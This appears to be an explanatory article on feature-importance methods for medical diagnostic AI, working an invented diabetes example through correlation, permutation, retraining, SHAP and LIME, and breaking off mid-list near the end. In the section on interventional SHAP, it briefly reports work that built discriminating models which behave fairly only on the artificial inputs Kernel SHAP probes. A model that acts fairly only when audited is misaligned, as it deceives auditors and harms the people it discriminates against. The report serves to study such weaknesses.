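# Feature importance and correlation as explanations of medical diagnostic AI

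## Diagnostic models, their inputs, and the two things one might explain

A diagnostic model is a computer program that takes in information about a patient and returns a diagnosis or, more often, a probability that the patient has a particular disease. Researchers and companies have built such models for diabetes, heart disease, sepsis, cancer and many other conditions. Many of these models are too complicated for a person to follow from input to output, so developers often attach an explanation. The most common kind is a list of the inputs that mattered most, each with a number called its feature importance, which measures how much the input matters to the model by some stated definition. For example, a doctor may read that a patient's predicted risk of diabetes is high mainly because of blood glucose, with poor sleep adding a little.

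A list of important features describes a model fitted to old records. It resembles the reasons one doctor might give another, but those usually concern the patient's body. Much of the trouble with feature importance in medicine starts from that difference.

### What goes in and what comes out

Medicine used prediction models long before AI. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Carriero, de Hond and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by what they estimate. A diagnostic model estimates whether a condition is present now, for instance whether an X-ray shows a fractured femur. A prognostic model estimates whether something will happen later, for instance death from cardiovascular disease within ten years.

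The simplest input is a table with one row per patient and one column per measurement. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses a public heart disease dataset of this kind, with 1,189 records from five hospital systems. Eleven columns give facts such as age, sex, cholesterol and type of chest pain, and a twelfth records the confirmed diagnosis, disease or no disease. Each measured item that a model receives is a feature, or input. The target is what the developers want to predict, here whether the patient has heart disease. The output is whatever the model returns.

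It is easy to confuse a model's output with its target. In diabetes diagnosis, the target is whether the patient has diabetes, while the output is a number such as 0.7. An explanation of how the model produced that number can be complete and correct even if the patient turns out not to have diabetes.

Other models take an image, and their features are the brightness values of its pixels. A chest X-ray can have millions of these values, and no single one means anything to a radiologist. Still others take a few sentences about a patient, perhaps followed by test results, and produce the name of a disease.

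Training sets a model's internal numbers. The developers gather records of patients whose diagnosis doctors have already settled and choose a type of formula with adjustable numbers. A computer then adjusts those numbers to bring the outputs as close as possible to the recorded targets across the whole dataset. Carriero and colleagues point out that developers can do this without considering causes. They need only association, which means any statistical dependence between two quantities, so that knowing one improves a guess about the other. (Correlation is its simplest, linear measure.) Training tends to give weight to any association in the records that lowers the error, whether it comes from biology, from the way a hospital schedules its scans or from chance.

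Much of what a doctor learns at the bedside or from laboratory tests is an effect of the disease. Fever, for example, is good evidence of infection, but the infection causes the fever. A model restricted to the causes of a disease would discard most of that evidence.

Deciding how to act requires knowledge of causes. An intervention sets a variable to a value from outside, whereas an observation only records the value it has. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026), a paper on feature importance and causal knowledge, formally defines an intervention as replacing whatever normally determines the variable with a fixed value, which cuts the variable off from its usual causes. A temperature of 37 degrees in an untreated patient is some evidence against an infection. The same reading an hour after a dose of paracetamol is much weaker evidence, because paracetamol lowers temperature without affecting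 the bacteria.

### Where diagnostic AI stands in late 2026

Most medical AI authorised in the United States works on images. Lee and Youn (2026), in *Clinical Specialty Expansion of AI-Enabled and Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,430 authorisations by the US Food and Drug Administration up to the end of 2025, 331 of them in 2025. Radiology's share was 77.5% from 2023 to 2025, down from 85.5% in the previous three years. The count is a rough guide to diagnostic AI, since it includes some devices with other purposes, such as planning radiotherapy, and counts an updated product again if the update received its own authorisation. It also doesn't measure use. Padmanabhan and colleagues cite a figure that only 12% of clinicians report using AI tools to assist with diagnosis.

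The newer systems take written cases and run on language models, the kind of program behind chatbots. A prominent example is Microsoft's MAI-DxO (MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator). *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an early version, which starts from two or three sentences about a patient. At each turn it can ask about the patient's history, order tests, or commit to a final diagnosis. One language model plays a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, with probabilities, and the second picks the tests that best separate them. Of the other three, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one holds down costs, and one checks the panel's work for consistency.

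These trials use published cases instead of live patients. A second language model holds the full case file and releases a finding only when the system, or a human doctor taking the same test, requests it. If either orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, this gatekeeper model makes up a result consistent with the rest of the file, because replying "not available" had turned out to hint that the line of inquiry was wrong. A third program compares the final diagnosis with the true one on a five-point scale and accepts diagnoses that score four or more, the level at which the patient's treatment would stay largely the same.

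Microsoft published its latest results on MAI-DxO, its diagnostic system, in *Science* in October 2026. According to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026), MAI-DxO found the right diagnosis in 83.2% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while generalist physicians who could consult reference materials found it in 36.1%. The gap persisted on 325 records of emergency admissions, where a large memory for rare diseases should matter less. The system scored 80.3% on these and the physicians 46.8%. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) adds that physicians without references solved 22% of the difficult cases, and that the system was compared with individual physicians, not specialist teams. The simulation could not measure what happens to patients after diagnosis. Microsoft plans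 a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

Other work from 2026 mostly agrees. epocrates' *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026) summarises another *Science* study, in which OpenAI's o1, now an old model, outperformed physicians on a range of diagnostic tasks, including real emergency department cases. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports more mixed results from a study by Arya Rao and colleagues, in which the models tested were highly accurate on the final diagnosis but weaker at drawing up the differential, the list of conditions that could account for the symptoms.

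The best systems now diagnose written cases far more accurately than individual generalists, but no one has yet shown how this affects patients in hospitals. Doctors still need explanations even when a system is right more often than they are, because a doctor who disagrees with it needs some way to tell which of them is wrong in that case.

MAI-DxO also differs from a table-based model in that its inputs vary from patient to patient, depending on which questions and tests it has requested. It therefore has no fixed set of columns to rank. Feature importance is best suited to models that take the same set of inputs for every patient, such as a table of laboratory values or, with some adaptation, an image of standard size.

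### Explaining the model and explaining the disease

Suppose a model flags a patient as at risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and the attached explanation lists low blood pressure as the leading factor. CHAI's *Causality in Explainable AI* uses this case to show how naturally a clinician concludes from the list that sepsis has made the blood pressure drop. That may well be true, but the explanation supports a different claim, that the model's output was high because the blood pressure entry was low.

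The claim about the output explains the model (why the program returned this number), while the claim about the patient explains at least part of the disease (why this person is or isn't ill). According to CHAI, current methods explain only the model. They explain the world only to the extent that the model matches it, and a model can be very accurate without matching it closely, because medical data contain many correlations that a model can exploit.

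Carriero and colleagues reach much the same conclusion, starting from the data. They treat asking which characteristics contribute to a model's prediction of breast cancer as a rewording of asking which characteristics are more common in women with breast cancer than in women without it, since the model makes its predictions from patterns in those women's records. By their reasoning, an account of how the model works also describes the data, but only as far as the account is accurate, and they warn that common methods simplify complex models a good deal.

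The two kinds of explanation also need different evidence. Anyone with access to a model can find out how it behaves by rerunning it with altered inputs, as often as they like and without risk to anyone. Finding out what causes a disease takes a randomised trial or, where a trial is impossible, observational data together with assumptions about what causes what. Rerunning the model cannot supply those assumptions. The difference matters because patients and doctors often want to know causes.

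An explanation can also cover either the model as a whole (a global explanation) or a single output for a single patient (a local one). A feature importance score for one prediction is called an attribution. In the heart disease data, Padmanabhan and colleagues found that the type of chest pain and the ST slope, a feature of the electrocardiogram, both had high importance in two quite different models. For one randomly chosen patient, the type of chest pain lowered the predicted risk by 0.15 and the ST slope raised it by 0.14. That patient's doctor could not have learned the direction of either effect from the overall ranking.

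### A small example with invented data

These distinctions are easier to keep track of in an example that specifies all the causes. Martin and Haufe supply most of one, in which a patient takes a blood glucose test for diabetes after ignoring the instruction to skip breakfast. Their example includes the disease, the breakfast and the glucose reading; the line for sleep below is an illustrative addition.

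- Diabetes: Y = 1 (ill) with probability 0.15, otherwise Y = 0.
- Breakfast: C, in grams of carbohydrate, follows a normal distribution with mean 60 and standard deviation 25.
- Glucose: G = 85 + 0.4C + 40Y + noise, where the noise has standard deviation 10.
- Sleep: S = 7 − 0.8Y + noise, in hours, where the noise has standard deviation 1.

If we read the lines as causes, each gram of carbohydrate raises the glucose reading by 0.4 units, and diabetes raises it by 40. Diabetes also reduces the patient's sleep by an average of 0.8 hours a night. Breakfast is unrelated to whether a patient has diabetes.

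The features are G, C and S, and the target is Y. The model is the least-squares formula, which has the smallest average squared difference between output and target of any linear formula in the three features.

output = 0.15 + 0.01634(G − 115) − 0.00654(C − 60) − 0.0327(S − 6.88)

The numbers 115, 60 and 6.88 are the population averages, so a patient who is average on every input gets 0.15, the share of people who have diabetes. Breakfast has a negative weight, but not because eating it improves health.

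Suppose a patient has a glucose of 140, eats a 60-gram breakfast and sleeps six hours. Glucose is 25 above average and adds 0.41 to the output. Breakfast is exactly average and adds nothing. Sleep is 0.88 hours below average and adds 0.03. The output is 0.59.

Across the whole population, the model's output averages 0.73 among people with diabetes and 0.05 among people without it, so it separates the groups fairly well. But the output can't always be read as a probability, because someone with a glucose of 95 and otherwise average values gets −0.18. A model for real use would have a formula that stays between 0 and 1. The only reason to prefer a straight line is that it makes the arithmetic easier to follow.

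The formula and its three weights fully and exactly explain this model as a whole, and the sum for the patient above does the same for one output. Neither explains the disease, because in this example none of the three features causes diabetes. Diabetes affects glucose and sleep, and breakfast is unrelated to it. If a sleeping pill gave the patient two more hours of sleep a night, the output would fall by about 0.07, but the patient's diabetes would not change.

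## Measuring how strongly each input goes with the output

Comparing weights is an unreliable way to rank the inputs of the diabetes formula, because each weight depends on the unit of its input. Sleep would rank first, with a weight of 0.0327, twice that of glucose. If the clinic recorded sleep in minutes instead of hours, the weight would shrink to 0.0005 and sleep would rank last, although every patient's output would stay the same. The measures below don't depend on units. Each gives a feature one score for a whole population of patients, so they are all global explanations.

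### Correlation and mutual information

Correlation compares one column of the table with the diagnosis and ignores every other column. Its formula is

corr(X, Y) = average of (X − mean of X)(Y − mean of Y) ÷ (SD of X × SD of Y)

where SD is the standard deviation. The result lies between −1 and 1, and 0 means that there is no straight-line trend. Diabetes raises glucose by 40 units and affects 15% of people, so the numerator for glucose is 40 × 0.15 × 0.85 = 5.1. The standard deviations are 20.1 for glucose and 0.357 for the diagnosis, which gives a correlation of 0.71. The same calculation gives −0.27 for sleep and 0 for breakfast.

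Correlating each feature with the model's output gives 0.86 for glucose, −0.33 for sleep and 0 for breakfast. These are the earlier figures divided by 0.82, the correlation between the output and the target. For a least-squares formula, on the data used to fit it, the two sets of correlations always differ by a constant factor like this, so they rank the features identically. For other models, the rankings can differ.

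Breakfast has zero correlation with the output, even though the model uses it for every patient. The formula subtracts 0.00654 for every gram of carbohydrate, so ten extra grams lower the output by 0.065. But they also raise the glucose reading by 4 units, which adds 0.065 back. On average, the two effects cancel.

Correlation also misses relationships that don't follow a straight line. Suppose a disease pushes some patients' temperature up and other patients' temperature down by the same amount. The average stays normal and the correlation can be zero, yet an extreme reading is good evidence of the disease. Mutual information picks up such patterns. It measures how far the joint frequencies of two quantities depart from what they would be if the quantities were unrelated:

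I(X; Y) = Σ p(x, y) log [p(x, y) ÷ (p(x) p(y))]

The sum runs over all pairs of values and is zero only when X gives no information about Y. Mutual information has no sign, so it doesn't show whether high or low values go with the disease. It is also zero for breakfast and diabetes.

### Shuffling a feature

The statistician Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. It measures how much a trained model relies on a feature, and it works for any model:

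1. Run the model on a set of patients and record its average error.
2. Shuffle one column, so that each patient receives, say, someone else's glucose reading. Leave the other columns alone.
3. Run the same model on the altered table and record the average error again.
4. Subtract the first error from the second. Repeat with new shuffles and average the results.

In symbols, with L for the error on one patient and f for the model,

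importance of feature j = average L(y, f(x with feature j shuffled)) − average L(y, f(x))

Shuffling isn't necessary for a least-squares formula. Hooker and Mentch (2019) proved in *Please Stop Permuting Features* that the expected rise in mean squared error from shuffling a feature is 2 × weight² × variance of the feature. For glucose this is 2 × 0.01634² × 404, or 0.216. It is 0.053 for breakfast and 0.002 for sleep.

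The 2 in that formula is there because shuffling supplies a wrong value rather than just hiding the feature, and the difference between two random patients' values has twice the variance of one patient's value. The original formula has a mean squared error of 0.041, and a model that gave everyone 0.15 would have an error of 0.128. Shuffling glucose raises the error to 0.257, about twice that of the model that uses no information about individual patients. The score for glucose therefore measures how much wrong readings increase the error, which is more than correct readings reduce it.

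Papers define permutation importance differently. *LUCID* (2026), which proposes a new importance measure, defines it as the average change in the model's output, with no reference to the diagnosis. For the diabetes formula, the two versions give the same numbers. For a badly fitted model they can differ a lot, because shuffling an input may change many outputs without making them less accurate.

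Padmanabhan and colleagues note that for tree models, instead of using permutation importance, researchers more often add up how well the splits on each feature separate the ill from the healthy. They also warn that importance scores don't show at what value a feature starts to matter or which other features it interacts with.

### Removing a feature and retraining

A more direct approach is to delete the column, train a new model in the same way on what remains, and see how much worse it does. Statisticians call this leave-one-covariate-out importance:

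importance of feature j = average L(y, f₋ⱼ(x without feature j)) − average L(y, f(x))

Here f₋ⱼ is the retrained model. It can rely more on the remaining features, so the score measures what the developers would lose if they stopped collecting the measurement. The method requires training a new model for each feature. Burk, Ewald and colleagues (2026), who describe software for computing importance scores in *xplainfi*, recommend training each model several times if training involves randomness.

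Hooker and Mentch show that deleting a feature from a least-squares formula raises the error by weight² × leftover variance, where leftover variance is the part of the feature's variance that a linear formula cannot predict from the other features. The leftover variance is 289 of the original 404 for glucose, 464 of 625 for breakfast, and nearly all of the original for sleep. Deleting glucose therefore raises the error by 0.077, breakfast by 0.020, and sleep by 0.001.

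| Measure | Glucose | Breakfast | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the target | 0.71 | 0 | −0.27 |
| Correlation with the output | 0.86 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Rise in squared error after shuffling | 0.216 | 0.053 | 0.002 |
| Rise in squared error after removal and retraining | 0.077 | 0.020 | 0.001 |

### Why breakfast and sleep change places

Glucose comes first in every row. Sleep ranks above breakfast by correlation but far below it by the other two measures, even though all three were calculated correctly.

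Suppose a doctor can ask a patient one question, about either sleep or breakfast. Which question is more useful depends on whether the doctor already has a glucose reading. With no information, the doctor's best guess has a mean squared error of 0.128. Asking about sleep lowers the error to 0.118, while asking about breakfast doesn't change it. The glucose reading alone brings the error down to 0.063. Asking about sleep then lowers it only to 0.061, but asking about breakfast lowers it to 0.042, because the answer shows how much of the glucose came from the meal. Statisticians call a feature that helps in this way a suppressor.

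Ewald, Bothmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Guide to Feature Importance Methods for Scientific Inference*, make the same distinction for a doctor with several biomarkers. The doctor may want to know whether a biomarker is associated with the disease, whether it is still needed when all the others are available, or whether a particular group of the others could replace it. They point out that each question needs a different score. Correlation and mutual information measure how strongly the biomarker alone is associated with the disease, and retraining measures what it adds to the others. To test whether a particular group could replace it, one can train a model on that group, add the biomarker and see whether the error falls.

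In practice, people may not choose a measure this carefully. Ewald and colleagues cite a study by Krishna and others in which practitioners chose between explanation methods mainly on superficial grounds, such as the year a method was published or whether its results matched their intuition.

### Combinations that single features hide

Breakfast is useful only alongside glucose. In a more extreme case, every feature is useless on its own. For example, an invented disease could have two symptoms, joint pain and a rash, that each occur in half of all patients, independently of each other. A patient has the disease when exactly one of the symptoms is present, a pattern logicians call an exclusive-or.

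Half of the patients with joint pain are ill, and so are half of the patients without it. The same is true of the rash. Each symptom therefore has zero correlation and zero mutual information with the disease. Anyone who screened the symptoms one at a time would discard both, even though together they determine the diagnosis in every case.

The other two measures do detect them. If a model has learned the rule perfectly, shuffling joint pain makes it wrong half the time. If the developers delete joint pain and retrain, the new model can do no better than predict 0.5 for everyone, and the squared error rises from 0 to 0.25. Ewald and colleagues use the same construction to show that a feature can have a high permutation importance even if it has no association with the target on its own.

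Something similar may have happened in a study of a real disease. *The role of “red flags” in the diagnostic work-up* (Pignolo, Sajeva and colleagues, 2026) examines hereditary transthyretin amyloidosis, a rare disorder that can damage the nerves and the heart. Using the records of 452 Sicilian patients who had taken a genetic test, the researchers trained a random forest to predict from warning signs who carried the mutation. Carpal tunnel syndrome in both wrists had no detectable association with the mutation on its own (p = 0.68), but it had the second-highest permutation importance. The researchers attribute this to the model's ability to use combinations of signs.

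That is plausible, but this comparison is less clear-cut than the invented one. The test of association used the 330 patients from western Sicily, while the shuffling used the 122 from the east, only 18 of whom carried the mutation. The syndrome was also more common in the east (63% of patients against 40%). Differences between the groups, or chance, could explain some of the gap between the two results.

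### Features that overlap

Medical measurements tend to move together, which makes all of these scores harder to interpret. Suppose the laboratory's software prints every glucose reading twice, so that the diabetes table has two identical glucose columns. Each column's correlation with the diagnosis is still 0.71, but least squares no longer has a single best formula, because different formulas give every real patient the same output. One column could have the entire original glucose weight of 0.01634, or each could have half. One column could also have double the original weight while the other has the original weight with a minus sign.

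Their importance scores are very different. With the weight split in half, shuffling either column raises the error by 0.054, so each copy of glucose appears to matter about as much as breakfast. With the doubled and negative weights, the scores are 0.863 and 0.216. If the developers delete either column and retrain, the error doesn't rise, because the other column contains the same information. By that measure, each glucose column ranks below sleep.

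Real data can produce the same kind of substitution. *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features*, from the documentation of the programming library scikit-learn, trains a random forest on breast cancer data. The forest is about 97% accurate, yet shuffling any single feature lowers its accuracy by at most 0.012. Taken at face value, these scores would mean that none of the features is important. The developers then grouped correlated features, kept one from each group and retrained the forest, which was still 97% accurate.

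Training can also produce weights that cancel. Ewald and colleagues simulated 10,000 records in which two features were near-copies of each other and unrelated to the target. A linear model trained on part of these data gave one feature a weight of 0.36 and the other −0.36. On unshuffled records the two terms almost cancelled, so they barely affected the predictions. Shuffling either feature broke the cancellation and raised the error, so both were rated as important.

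Shuffling also creates patients who could not exist. Hooker and Mentch give the example of pregnant men, which result from shuffling pregnancy in a table that also records sex. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, mention retired children. Medical tables contain many such related measurements. *Characterizing the contribution of dependent features in XAI methods* (2023) uses nine measurements from heart scans, including the volume of the left ventricle when full, its volume after a beat, and the volume of blood pumped out. The third is the first minus the second, so replacing any one of them with another patient's value usually produces a combination that no heart could have.

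A model has no training examples near these patients, and its outputs for them can be erratic. Hooker and Mentch tested how this affects importance rankings, using simulated data with ten features, two of them strongly correlated. In the true formula, each of the two had the same weight as each of three uncorrelated features. For random forests and neural networks, shuffling ranked the correlated pair above those three, and often above a feature whose true weight was 20% larger. For linear models, shuffling ranked the features correctly, because a straight line extends predictably into regions without data.

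So overlap lowered the scores in the breast cancer data and raised them in the simulation. It lowers them when a model spreads its weight over features that can substitute for one another, and raises them when the model makes erratic predictions for impossible patients. Readers can't tell from the score alone which has happened. *TRIP* (2025) offers a statistical test for scores inflated by impossible patients.

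### Attempts to correct for overlap

One remedy is conditional permutation importance, which replaces a patient's glucose with a value that would be plausible given that patient's breakfast and sleep. Borgonovo and colleagues propose doing this by predicting each feature from the others, shuffling only the prediction errors among patients, and adding the shuffled errors back to the predictions. They first convert every feature to a common bell-shaped scale, which keeps the new values within the range of the real ones.

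The drawback is that overlapping features get low scores, much as they do under retraining, because a feature that the others largely determine can vary only slightly. Hooker and Mentch accept this and recommend conditional shuffling or retraining. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider these low scores as serious a problem as the impossible patients. Their alternative is to make small changes to a feature near real patients' values, record how the output changes, and accumulate those changes over the feature's range.

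The disagreement is partly about what the score is for. Zhu and Apley want to describe how a given formula turns inputs into outputs, and a near-zero score for a heavily weighted feature is misleading for that purpose. But a hospital should want the near-zero score when it is deciding whether to pay for a second test that duplicates the first.

### A ranking that changed with the model

A case study on heart attacks shows how unstable a published ranking can be. In *A Perspective on Explainable Artificial Intelligence Methods*, Salih, Raisi-Estabragh and colleagues (2024) used data on 1,500 people from UK Biobank, a large British health database, to train four kinds of model to separate those who had had a heart attack from those who hadn't. All four used the same ten features and reached similar accuracy. The researchers then ranked the features with SHAP, which is based on Shapley values.

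The four rankings differed considerably. Body mass index, for example, came last in two models, seventh in another and third in the fourth. Salih and colleagues point out that most of the features, including body mass index and high cholesterol, overlapped, and that a feature significantly associated with heart attacks can get a low score if other features already provide the same information. The study can't show how much of the disagreement came from overlap and how much from the models themselves. Some of the disagreement may mean very little, since the five lowest scores in one model were all close to zero and their order could easily be due to chance.

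The researchers recommend checking stability by removing the top feature, retraining, and seeing how much the ranking of the remaining features changes. Later work by Burk and colleagues helps interpret the disagreement by distinguishing a feature's importance to one fitted model, to a method of training models, and to the best possible prediction from the data. Body mass index can be important to one model and unimportant to another without contradiction. A general claim about how well it predicts heart attacks requires approximating the best possible prediction, which in practice means trying many kinds of model.

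### Scores that don't add up

These importance scores don't necessarily add up to the total reduction in error. In the original diabetes example, the three features together reduce the squared error by 0.087, from 0.128 to 0.041, but the scores from removal and retraining add up to 0.098. The sum is larger because part of the reduction requires both glucose and breakfast. Removing either one loses that part, so it counts towards both scores. Shapley values divide such joint gains among the features, so that the scores add up to the total.

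## Dividing one patient's prediction among the inputs

One patient in the invented diabetes population is a woman without the disease. She ate 110 grams of carbohydrate at breakfast before the test, has a glucose of 129 and slept 5.5 hours. The formula outputs 0.097 for her, which is 0.053 below the population average of 0.15. An attribution method has to divide that gap among glucose, breakfast and sleep.

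One way to divide a patient's prediction among the inputs is to start from the average prediction, reveal the patient's values one at a time, and credit each feature with the resulting change in output. However, a feature's credit can depend on the order in which the values are revealed. For example, a large breakfast carries no information about diabetes by itself, but it is quite informative once the glucose reading is known.

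### Averaging over every order

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley dealt with the same problem in the early 1950s, for players who earn a payoff together and have to share it. His answer was to average over all possible orders. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, picture the players joining one by one, each demanding as pay whatever their arrival adds. A player's Shapley value is the average of these demands. For predictions, the features are the players:

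share of feature j = Σ [|S|! (M − |S| − 1)! ÷ M!] × [v(S with j) − v(S)]

Here M is the number of features, S is a set of features that doesn't include j, and |S| is the size of that set. The sum runs over all such sets. The term v(S) is the output we would expect if we knew only the features in S. The fraction with the factorials is the proportion of orderings of the features in which exactly the members of S come before j. With three features there are six orderings. Glucose comes first in two of them, last in two, second after breakfast in one and second after sleep in one, so the weights are 1/3, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/6.

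Shapley values are the only shares with all four of these properties:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the patient's output minus the average output.
- Symmetry: two features that add the same amount to every set get equal shares.
- Dummy: a feature that adds nothing to any set gets zero.
- Linearity: if v is the sum of two other functions, each share is the sum of the shares under those two.

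Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, used this uniqueness result to build a family of methods called SHAP, for Shapley additive explanations. Many of them are shortcuts, because the exact formula needs v for every possible set of features. The number of sets grows from 8 for three features to more than a billion for thirty. Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for the exact formula at about ten features. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose shortcut, estimates the shares from a sample of the sets.

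The four properties constrain how to divide v, but not how to calculate it. The diabetes formula needs all three numbers, so someone has to decide what the output would be if the glucose reading were missing, and that choice changes the explanation.

### What it means to leave a feature out

The interventional (or marginal) version keeps the known features at the patient's values and fills in the others with values from other patients, even if the combination is implausible, then averages the outputs. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows that for a linear formula, the shares are the same weight-times-distance terms that made up the first patient's output, and the order makes no difference.

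| | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Base (average output) | | 0.150 |
| Glucose | 0.01634 × (129 − 115) | +0.229 |
| Breakfast | −0.00654 × (110 − 60) | −0.327 |
| Sleep | −0.0327 × (5.5 − 6.88) | +0.045 |
| Output | | 0.097 |

A naive reader would take this to mean that her high blood sugar and short sleep raise her risk of diabetes, but her large breakfast lowers it by more than they raise it. That reader might then tell her to keep eating large breakfasts.

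The arithmetic is exact, but the sentence is wrong about her body. In this population, healthy people who eat 110 grams have an average glucose of 85 + 0.4 × 110 = 129, which is exactly her reading. People with diabetes average 169 after the same meal. Breakfast gets a large negative share because it explains her glucose without diabetes. The positive share for glucose is also misleading, since a reading of 129 after that meal is strong evidence against diabetes.

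The conditional version (also called observational) fills the gaps with what the known features imply. It defines v(S) as the average output among patients who share this patient's known values. If we know only that she ate 110 grams, we should expect a glucose of 135 instead of 115, and the expected output stays at 0.15. If we know only that she slept 5.5 hours, the probability that she has diabetes doubles from 15% to 30%, so we should expect a somewhat higher glucose too. The example specifies every probability, which makes it possible to calculate the contributions exactly:

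| Order of revealing | Glucose | Breakfast | Sleep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose, breakfast, sleep | +0.114 | −0.216 | +0.049 |
| Glucose, sleep, breakfast | +0.114 | −0.261 | +0.094 |
| Breakfast, glucose, sleep | −0.102 | 0 | +0.049 |
| Breakfast, sleep, glucose | −0.195 | 0 | +0.142 |
| Sleep, glucose, breakfast | +0.066 | −0.261 | +0.142 |
| Sleep, breakfast, glucose | −0.195 | 0 | +0.142 |
| Average (the share) | −0.033 | −0.123 | +0.103 |

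The patient, the formula and the output are the same as before, and every row adds up to the same gap of −0.053. Glucose now has a negative share because in three of the six orders her breakfast is already known and her reading is lower than expected. Sleep's share has more than doubled because it includes what short sleep suggests about her glucose.

### True to the model or true to the data

Researchers have argued over these two versions since 2019. Aas and colleagues defend the conditional one because they want v(S) to be the best guess at the output from the known features, and the conditional average has the smallest expected squared error. Filling the gaps with unrelated patients' values means assuming that the features are independent, which medical measurements rarely are. They warn that the resulting explanations can be very wrong, even for a linear model.

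Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, then used the interventional ones as an approximation that was easier to compute. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue that SHAP should have been defined with the interventional averages instead. They argue that to find out what an input does to a program, one should set its value directly and leave the other inputs alone. This intervenes only on the numbers that enter the program, so it requires no knowledge of what causes what in the patient.

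Their main example has two features that are each 0 or 1 and always equal, and a model that simply returns the first. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above average, and the conditional version gives each feature 0.25, even though the model ignores the second. The same would happen if a laboratory recorded every glucose reading in two columns and the model used only one of them. The dummy property still holds, because learning the value of the unused copy changes the expected output. The property applies to v, which now depends on the data as well as the model.

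Chen and colleagues found the same effect in real health data. They trained a linear model on 25,535 people from a US national health survey, using age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference to predict death within five years. The model did not use body mass index, so the interventional scores for it were zero, but the conditional scores were not, because body mass index is correlated with features the model did use. Chen and colleagues consider this useful because conditional scores can expose a model that relies on stand-ins for a characteristic its developers deliberately excluded.

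They conclude that the right version depends on the purpose, and support this with two experiments. In the first, a model predicted which borrowers would default on a loan. The researchers set each applicant's highest-scoring features to the average, one after another, and predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking than the conditional one. In the second, they used real gene measurements from leukaemia patients but simulated the response to a drug, making it depend on 40 of 1,000 genes. The conditional ranking recovered more of the 40. They therefore describe interventional scores as "true to the model" and conditional scores as "true to the data".

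The loan result was close to guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional score is exactly the change in the model's output from setting a feature to its average. The gene result is more informative, but it depended partly on the type of model. The researchers first used one that tends to pick a single gene from a correlated group and drop the others. When they switched to a model that spreads its weight over the group, the interventional scores were also spread across the correlated genes.

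Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, find serious faults in both versions. Conditional scores depend on which features the analyst lists. With two features A and B, the score for A gives equal weight to what A adds alone and what it adds after B. If the analyst also lists an exact copy of B, those weights become 1/3 and 2/3, and the score for A changes even though the model's outputs don't. Two audits of effectively the same model could therefore give A different scores.

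The interventional version has the same problem as shuffling, since it runs the model on patients who could not exist. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Slack and others, who exploited this by building models that discriminated against real people but gave unbiased outputs on the artificial cases that Kernel SHAP generates. As a result, the explanations made the models look fair.

Later authors have mostly defended the interventional version or tried to improve it. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, shows that, for two correlated features, the conditional scores average the results of assuming that the first feature drives the second and that the second drives the first. He rejects conditional scores for that reason and regards impossible patients as a practical problem that better methods may reduce. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional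 Shapley Values*, propose one such method, which still sets features from outside but discards unrealistic combinations. Other, causal versions change the averaging to reflect assumptions about which features cause which.

On the narrow question of what a program did with its inputs, Janzing and colleagues have the better argument, and common SHAP software uses the interventional version they favor. But if a medical paper reports only "SHAP values" without naming the version, readers can't tell whether sleep added 0.045 or 0.103 to this patient's output.

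### LIME

A different approach is to replace the complicated model with a simple one that imitates it near a single patient. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations):

1. Generate many artificial patients by altering the real patient's values.
2. Run the model on each of them.
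3. Give more weight to the artificial patients who most resemble the real one.
4. Fit a simple formula, usually a linear one with few features, to the outputs. Its weights are the explanation.

If the model is the diabetes formula, a perfect LIME fit returns the formula's weights for every patient. By size, these weights rank sleep first and breakfast last, the reverse of the interventional SHAP ranking for the patient above, and sleep's weight has the opposite sign to its SHAP value. Both explanations are correct, because LIME's number for sleep is the change in the output from one more hour, while SHAP's is the effect of her short night compared with an average one. LIME's ranking, like any ranking by weight, also depends on the inputs' units.

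Padmanabhan and colleagues note that LIME's scores don't sum to the difference between the patient's output and the average, so there is no total to check them against. They also warn that small changes in the random sampling can produce different explanations for the same patient. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) measured how much explanations changed after sorting numerical features into a few coarse bins. With five or more bins, LIME's scores changed no more than random sampling already made them change between two runs on the same data. With three bins, SHAP's scores typically shifted by about 5% of their total, which was enough to reorder the middle of the ranking but left the top three features in place. Some explanations changed substantially even though the prediction had hardly changed.

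### What the scores can't reveal about a model

With the diabetes formula, a doctor who sees a positive score for glucose can correctly infer that a slightly higher reading would have given a higher output. For complicated models, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) that the same inference can be no more reliable than a guess.

If a model uses only glucose, the SHAP score is the output at the patient's reading minus the average output. With a score of 0.1, the output could be rising, falling or flat at that reading, because the score compares the output with an average over patients whose readings may be far away. Bilodeau and colleagues show that any score can occur with any behaviour of the model near the patient.

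Their theorem needs three conditions:

- The method is complete, so that its scores sum to the output minus the average output, and linear. Linear here means that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP meets both requirements, as does Integrated Gradients, a method common for images.
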